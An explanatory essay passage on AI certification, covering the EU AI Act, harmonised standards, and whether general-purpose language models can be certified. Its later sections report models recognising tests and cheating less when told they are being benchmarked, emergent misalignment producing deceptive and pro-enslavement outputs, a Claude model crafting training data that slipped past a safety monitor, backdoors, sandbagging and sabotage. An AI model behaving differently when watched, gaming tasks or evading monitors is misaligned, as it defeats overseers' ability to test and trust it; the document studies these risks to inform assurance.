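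Epic sold its sepsis model without FDA clearance, and no other regulator had reviewed it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from device regulation if it supports a doctor's decision and lets the doctor independently review the basis for its recommendation. In 2022, the FDA said in guidance that it regards sepsis-warning software as a device, and in 2024 it authorised a sepsis test from another company, Prenosis, through the De Novo route. An FDA review of Epic's model would probably have helped if the agency had required results from hospitals that played no part in the model's development.

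Epic's model used logistic regression, not a neural network. Logistic regression is a simple statistical method that multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. Epic's engineers could read every weight, but outsiders couldn't because Epic kept the details secret. The failure shows that a readable model can also fail at a new hospital, and that someone has to test it there. It is poor evidence that opaque networks are especially dangerous.

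### What the EU AI Act requires

The FDA reviews AI mostly under rules written for other devices, whereas the EU's AI Act of 2024 was written specifically for AI. The Act imposes its main technical duties on high-risk systems. These include AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, and AI for uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and face recognition. EASA has proposed separate rules for aviation in response to the Act.

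The requirements for high-risk systems are in Articles 9 to 15, which ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, reproduces:

| Article | Subject | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them until the remainder is acceptable, and test the system |
| 10 | Data | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible |
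| 11 | Documentation | Write technical documents that let an authority check compliance |
| 12 | Records | Make the system log events automatically |
| 13 | Transparency | Enable users to interpret the output, and tell them how accurate the system is |
| 14 | Human oversight | Enable a person to monitor, override and stop the system |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an appropriate level of each throughout the system's life |

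Article 9 requires developers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This resembles the retinopathy trial, where the developers couldn't lower the targets after seeing the results. But the Act doesn't set the thresholds. The developer of an eye-screening system could choose a target of detecting 85% of patients with the disease, or 70%, and would have to defend that choice as suitable for the system's purpose. Articles 9 to 15 contain no numerical limit like the FAA's one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

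Article 15 is just as open-ended. It requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, a standard that a developer could always spend more money trying to meet. The Act lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate, but doesn't specify how large an alteration a network has to withstand. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

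None of this applies yet. Most high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of the European Parliament and Council (2026), an amendment adopted that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It cites delayed technical standards as one reason.

The amendment also protects systems already on sale. If a developer has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This lets hospitals keep equipment that works. It also gives developers a reason to avoid updating an ageing network, because retraining it to fix a weakness might count as a significant change and make all the new requirements apply.

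### When an outside body must be involved

Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. It counts as certification only if an independent body makes the decision, and for many high-risk systems the developer decides alone. When the law requires an outside assessor, it is usually a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated to assess products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* gives the rules for the listed uses, and the 2026 amendment gives the current rules for products.

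| Kind of system | Example | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| AI in a regulated product | Eye-disease screening | A notified body, if the law for that product requires one |
| Biometrics | Remote face recognition | A notified body, unless the developer has fully applied harmonised standards or official specifications |
| Other listed uses | Sorting job applications | The developer |

A medical system such as IDx-DR would need to be assessed by a notified body, which is an outside assessor, because EU device law requires this for nearly all software that informs a diagnosis. The notified body will check compliance with the AI Act during the same assessment. Some other product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows official standards. The AI Act keeps this option for products that contain high-risk AI, provided that the manufacturer also applies standards or official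 specifications covering all the AI requirements.

The rules for medical AI may also become lighter. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that developers can skip the matching duties in the AI Act.

Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a procedure for certifying machine learning at TÜV AUSTRIA, a company that inspects and certifies products. It includes checks for errors such as a developer reporting the training-set score as the test-set score. They limited the procedure to low-risk systems trained on labelled examples and thought that robots sharing a workspace with people were still some time away from certification. This earlier plan was more cautious than the AI Act, which has notified bodies assess much riskier systems.

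### The unfinished standards

Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general wording into technical instructions. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them for ten areas, including data, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Developers don't have to follow the standards, but they have a strong incentive to, because a system that complies with a standard referenced in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, an authority that disagrees then has to show that the system falls short.

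CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. That October, they adopted an "exceptional package of measures" (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025), including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed for the last quarter of 2026. By late October 2026, only one harmonised standard was out, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide the Parliament's researchers keep up to date.

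That standard, EN 18286, covers the developer's quality management system. It applies to organisations that provide AI systems in any sector, according to EVS's *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026). An auditor could use it to check that a company has a procedure for approving changes to a network, but it doesn't specify how accurate the network should be.

The standards that matter most for testing and transparency are still drafts. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists a planned standard on trustworthiness, with one part on logging, transparency and human oversight and another on accuracy and robustness. Until these parts are final, nobody can say whether they will set minimum scores or only give developers a method for choosing and reporting their own. Common minimum scores would be hard to set because the same standard has to apply to both eye screening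 and credit scoring.

The delay could mean that developers of face recognition need an outside assessment from a notified body. They can avoid one only by applying harmonised standards or the official specifications that can stand in for them, and both may be unavailable when the rules take effect. Developers of hiring software assess themselves with or without them.

### How much understanding the rules ask for

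The AI Act permits opaque networks in high-risk uses, even though the European Commission gives opacity as a reason for having the Act. According to the Commission's *AI Act* page, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so it can be hard to tell whether someone was treated unfairly in a hiring decision.

Article 13 comes closest to requiring an explanation. Users must be able to interpret the system's output, but the instructions have to describe the system's ability to explain that output only "where applicable" (European Commission, *Article 13*). A developer whose network offers no explanations could argue that this part doesn't apply. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations. For an eye-screening system, this means knowing that it misses about one case in eight and doesn't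 work with other cameras. A trial can supply that knowledge without showing how the network works.

FDA review requires even less explanation, but under American law, software whose reasoning a doctor can check may be exempt from review altogether. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so it wouldn't cover a system like IDx-DR. It relies on the doctor's judgement as the safeguard, which works only if the doctor has the time and knowledge to check. A nurse who gets dozens of sepsis alerts in a shift may not be able to check them all.

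Both systems therefore accept measured performance and good records in place of an explanation of how the network works. This is defensible for a screening test that was evaluated in a 900-patient trial. It is harder to defend for a product cleared as equivalent to an older one based on stored scans, or for hiring software whose developer set the passing threshold and ran the evaluation itself. The problem in those cases is the quality and independence of the measurements, and understanding how the network works would only partly make up for it.

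Under the AI Act, a notified body can ask for the training and test data, and can demand further tests or run its own. If every other reasonable way of checking compliance has failed, it can also request the trained model and its weights. It could then run the network on new patients' images, search for adversarial examples or use a verifier to prove small robustness properties. It would learn almost nothing about which patients the network will miss just by reading the weights.

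## Can general-purpose models be certified?

An eye-screening system has one task and one approved camera, so a trial with 900 patients could test it much as clinics would use it. People can use a general-purpose model for many tasks its developer never specified. The same large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, may draft a letter, advise a patient and run commands on a company's computers. The authorities that approve aircraft, cars and medical devices have no procedure for certifying such a model by itself. The EU AI Act's conformity assessment applies to particular high-risk systems.

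### No stated domain and no full specification

The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know where people will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, conclude that whoever builds an application on the model must therefore write the requirements and analyse the hazards. They also report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check software against its specification. The accidents came from flaws in the safety requirements and the steps before them, and the model's developer can't do that work.

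The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular aircraft. A medical regulator could likewise assess a hospital's triage assistant instead of the language model inside it. But the assistant's supplier may not control that model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a model's owner can update it without notice, so the supplier can't ensure that the assistant stays as the regulator assessed it. A contract for a fixed version would solve that problem, but the supplier would still know less than the developer about how the model was made.

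Operational testing also becomes harder, because nobody knows how often each kind of situation occurs across all the uses of a language model, and a popular new product could change those frequencies within weeks.

### Models that recognise tests

A test is evidence about later use only if the system behaves the same way in both. Software that controls an aircraft's elevators cannot distinguish a test rig from an aircraft, but language models can often distinguish a test from real use, so they could behave differently in each.

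In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Each company's newest model scored highest among its own models, though Anthropic's lowest-scoring model was also a smaller one. In the first large measurement, Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 when the model was working as an agent. The two studies used different transcripts, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

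Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on how often a model would notice a test without being asked, if it answers honestly. Researchers can also look for signs of recognition inside a model. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes such measurements from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

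Other evidence on that question is mixed. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one study found that raising or lowering a model's awareness of tests changed its safety-related behaviour, but the direction of the change differed between models. Another found at most small effects when researchers added or removed a model's written remarks about being tested.

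*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a larger effect from a quick experiment. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task that offered a tempting way to do so. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%, so a tester who always included that line would have underestimated the model's cheating almost fivefold. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

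The 3/N rule shows how recognition weakens a test record. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only (1 − r)N of the N tests then count, and if none of them shows a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is

3 / ((1 − r) × N).

If r were 43%, 3,000 tests without a failure would support a limit of one failure in 570 uses, instead of one in 1,000. That weaker limit would be tolerable if the tests the model recognised were a random sample. But *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on an earlier model, reports that the clearest remarks about being tested came mainly in the most extreme scenarios and in those designed to look like tests. Extreme scenarios often test for the most serious failures. If a model recognises every test for one kind of failure, its results on those tests support no limit on how often that failure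 will occur in use.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Such an assessment examines whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended. Anthropic has worked to make its tests more realistic, but the evaluator's decision was reasonable because good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

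### Emergent misalignment

Careful control of training may not make up for unreliable tests. Learning assurance assumes that a reviewer who has checked the training data knows roughly what the network will learn. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports an exception. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further, on answers to programming requests. The code in these answers contained security flaws that the answers didn't mention. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming, acted deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans.

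In a talk also named *Emergent Misalignment*, the speaker reports that training on secure code produced no such behaviour, and that training on insecure code produced almost none if the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The answers in those examples were as insecure as in the main experiment, so a reviewer who checked only the code would have missed what made the difference.

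*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes a pre-publication survey in which experts found this result highly unexpected. The same paper reproduces the effect with other narrowly harmful data and in models with as few as half a billion weights. *Open problems in emergent misalignment* adds that models fine-tuned identically except for the random seed become misaligned to different degrees, much as the copies of ResNet-50 differed on damaged pictures.

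The main lesson for process-based assurance is that hazard analysis can miss effects nobody has reason to look for. An engineer assessing the fine-tuning would have thought of security holes in customers' software and tested the model's code, but would have had no obvious reason to ask the model about human slavery. Now that the effect is known, it makes sense for developers to repeat a broad set of tests after every round of fine-tuning. This protects only against effects that those tests can reveal, and the next unexpected effect may be of a different kind.

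*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) has since offered a partial explanation. It reports that a model can also learn the narrow bad habit alone, but that the broad version fits the training examples better and is more stable. This helps engineers understand past results, but a safety case would need a prediction before training. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to make such predictions from the training data.

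### Training data that passed a safety screen

A good process would have kept undisclosed insecure code out of the training data. Developers screen data for harmful content partly for this reason. Anthropic tested one such screen in October 2026. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model to write fine-tuning examples that would misalign a small research model but get past a monitor like the ones in Anthropic's production systems. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts.

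The experiment shows that data can pass such a screen and still teach a model harmful behaviour. It deliberately favoured the attacker, though. Real attackers may not have the monitor to practise on, and the screen is only one of several defences. Anthropic never deployed the resulting models, and the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary data would have the same effect by accident.

An inspector can therefore treat a clean screening record as evidence that the data contain little of the harmful material the screen was built to find. The record is much weaker evidence that the trained model will be safe. It is weakest if someone chose or adjusted the data after seeing the screen's results, just as a test set loses its value once developers use it to improve a network. A process standard could limit access to the screen and require fresh checks of the trained model, but those checks would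 bring back the problem of models recognizing when they are being tested.

### Testing the developer's understanding

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the screened-data study, had proposed in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) to test how well developers understand their model once it has dangerous abilities. He doubted that behavioural tests could show a capable model to be safe, because it might behave well only while being watched. Developers could use any method, but would have to show that they knew what the model was doing and why.

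This would turn Bloomfield and Rushby's demand for understanding into a test that a developer could pass or fail. One candidate is an auditing game, in which one team plants a hidden flaw in a model and another team has to find it. Another is to ask developers to predict how a model will behave after training. Hubinger saw weaknesses in both, including that people who predict ordinary behaviour well may still fail to predict deception. The survey about emergent misalignment was in effect an informal version of the second test, and the experts failed to predict the model's behaviour.

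Much of the hope for passing such examinations rests on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the long-term goal to a brain scan for AI models, and said Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that the tools make errors and can miss things, so they can't establish that a model has no hidden aims. He still wanted them as one of several layers of defence.

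The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, because a tool that finds most problems can still be too unreliable to rule one out. How much such a tool helps depends on its miss rate m. Suppose an assessor begins with confidence p that a model has no serious flaw, and that a sound model always passes the audit. After a pass, the assessor's confidence is

p / (p + (1 − p) × m).

If an assessor starts at 50% confidence, a pass from a tool that misses one flaw in ten would raise it to 91%, without complete understanding of the model. But the miss rate, m, is hard to measure. In one Anthropic auditing game, auditors examined three models trained to sabotage the company's work overtly and two harmless ones, and classified all five correctly. Catching three out of three is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence, and at that rate a pass would raise the assessor's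 confidence from 50% to only 61%. The game also covered only overt sabotage, which the models' visible behaviour exposed, so the result is weak evidence about interpretability.

Larger collections could give much better figures. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes AuditBench, a set of 56 models in which researchers planted hidden behaviours. A method that found every one would have a miss rate of at most about 5%, enough to raise confidence from 50% to 95%. Both figures would apply only to flaws like the planted ones, and nobody knows how closely those resemble flaws that arise in ordinary training.

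Some results since 2025 support Amodei's optimism. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activity before and after harmful fine-tuning. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), they found patterns that correspond to a "misaligned persona", which predict the bad behaviour and can switch it on or off. A developer could look for these patterns after each round of training. The internal evidence behind the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 is another success, since transcripts alone might not have revealed that the model had detected the test.

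Other results support Nanda. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, which are planted behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, in 16 models with up to eight billion weights. They changed the models' internal activity along a direction that earlier research had used to detect such behaviour, but this worked no better than changing it in random directions. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, though a real user wouldn't know the trigger. The study is small, and failing to remove a behaviour is different from failing to detect it. Still, it illustrates how a method that works on one set of planted flaws may not work for another use.

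On this evidence, interpretability can already add to a safety case by revealing specific, known kinds of problems, but it can't yet support the claim that a model has no serious flaws.

### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Developers can't list every use of a general-purpose model, so safety cases for these models usually concern particular severe harms, such as help with a biological weapon. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes several possible arguments, and Lee and colleagues describe others. The main arguments differ in how much understanding they require.

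| Argument | What the developer claims | Does it require understanding of the model? | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't do the harmful task | No | When the model can do the task, or might be hiding that it can |
| Outside safeguards | Other measures would prevent the harm | Little, if the measures don't rely on the model | When the model or its users can defeat the measures |
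| Comparison | The model adds little to the risk that already exists | No | When it is clearly more capable than the alternatives |
| Trustworthiness | The model could do the harm but won't | Yes, for a strong claim | When its good behaviour in tests is no longer reliable evidence |

The comparison argument also needs a fixed baseline. If each new model is allowed to be up to 10% riskier than the one before, the risk after ten models could reach 2.6 times the original.

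**Inability** is the most useful argument for now. In a case about cyberattacks, for example, the developer works out what an attacker would need to do and tests the model on those tasks or on easier versions. If it fails the easier ones, it will presumably fail the real ones. Nobody has to know why it fails, but the testers must show that they gave it good tools and instructions and that it didn't deliberately underperform. Even a model with frozen weights can become more capable when someone builds better tools around it, so the developer must renew the argument after release too.

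Parts of this argument no longer hold for the leading models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic now relies on safeguards against that risk. It still says, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot reach the next threshold, which is replacing the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon.

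Tests for an ability may stop being informative before a model fully has that ability. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6, released earlier in 2026, couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR found that the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. These people know the work well, but their opinions are weaker evidence than a test the model has failed, and they work for the company that sells the model.

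Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related criticism in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writing that decisions about such thresholds ultimately rest on impressions, although most of them turn out well. In one exercise, experts worked with Mythos 5.2 on biological scenarios, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz asks what score would have crossed the threshold. The retinopathy trial set its target of detecting 85% of patients in advance, and a regulator could demand that the threshold be set in advance here too.

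A **trustworthiness** argument becomes necessary when a model is able to cause serious harm and outside safeguards aren't enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a detailed argument of this kind, claiming that severe misalignment across many uses is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed in the models it covers. The evidence is experience with earlier models, the way Anthropic trained the new ones, and the results of its alignment assessment. Engineers justify confidence in conventional software in much the same way. But emergent misalignment makes it harder to infer a model's behaviour from how it was trained, and models' ability to recognise tests makes the assessment less reliable.

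The argument also depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have a strong ability to misbehave without Anthropic noticing. Anthropic's earlier *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 includes a similar claim about the ability to undermine the assessment itself. More capable models could therefore undermine both the inability argument and the trustworthiness argument. Anthropic acknowledges that such abilities may be stronger than it believes, that they may change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than it thinks.

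In its documentation for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low", a change it had discussed in the August report. It cites greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents during cybersecurity tests. Its willingness to revise the estimate is a good sign, but neither rating gives an upper bound on failures, which Bloomfield and Rushby require for assurance.

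Inability arguments that don't depend on understanding how a model works should hold longest for small models and for harms that require skills far beyond the model's present ones. For the most capable models, they may hold for only a few releases in any one area. Nobody can reliably say when they will stop holding, because the exact time a particular ability will appear can't be predicted.

### What exists in place of certification

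Published safety frameworks are the most common substitute for certification. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI have each written one. A framework typically lists dangerous abilities, the tests for them and the safeguards that the company will add when a model reaches a threshold. California already requires large developers to publish frameworks, and New York will from January 2027. Outsiders can use a framework to check whether a company did what it promised, but not whether the promises were adequate, because the company chose the thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby found that the frameworks they examined relied on weak assurance, such as having testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and on developers adjusting the model when the testers succeeded.

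**Embedded evaluators** can see information that a developer hasn't published. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

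Such evaluators can attest that a company ran the tests it described, that its public conclusions match its internal evidence, and that its final report didn't omit staff concerns. METR's observation about the survey of 16 people shows how valuable such checks can be even from outside the company. However, even evaluators with full access can't measure a failure rate that no feasible test would reveal, and they have as much trouble as the company in testing models that recognise tests. They also don't decide whether a model may be sold, and unlike bank examiners, they need the company's agreement to get access.

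From 2028, Illinois will require **annual independent audits** of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, giving outsiders a role that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this as the first such requirement in a state law (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). An auditor can examine records, interview staff and report whether a company followed its stated procedures. But without an agreed limit on failures and a credible way to measure them, the auditor can't attest that the model is safe enough for a particular use.

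A yearly audit also can't keep up with individual model releases. Anthropic published its documentation for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and released Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks later. At that pace, several new models could enter service between audits, so an auditor would mainly report on how the company makes its decisions.
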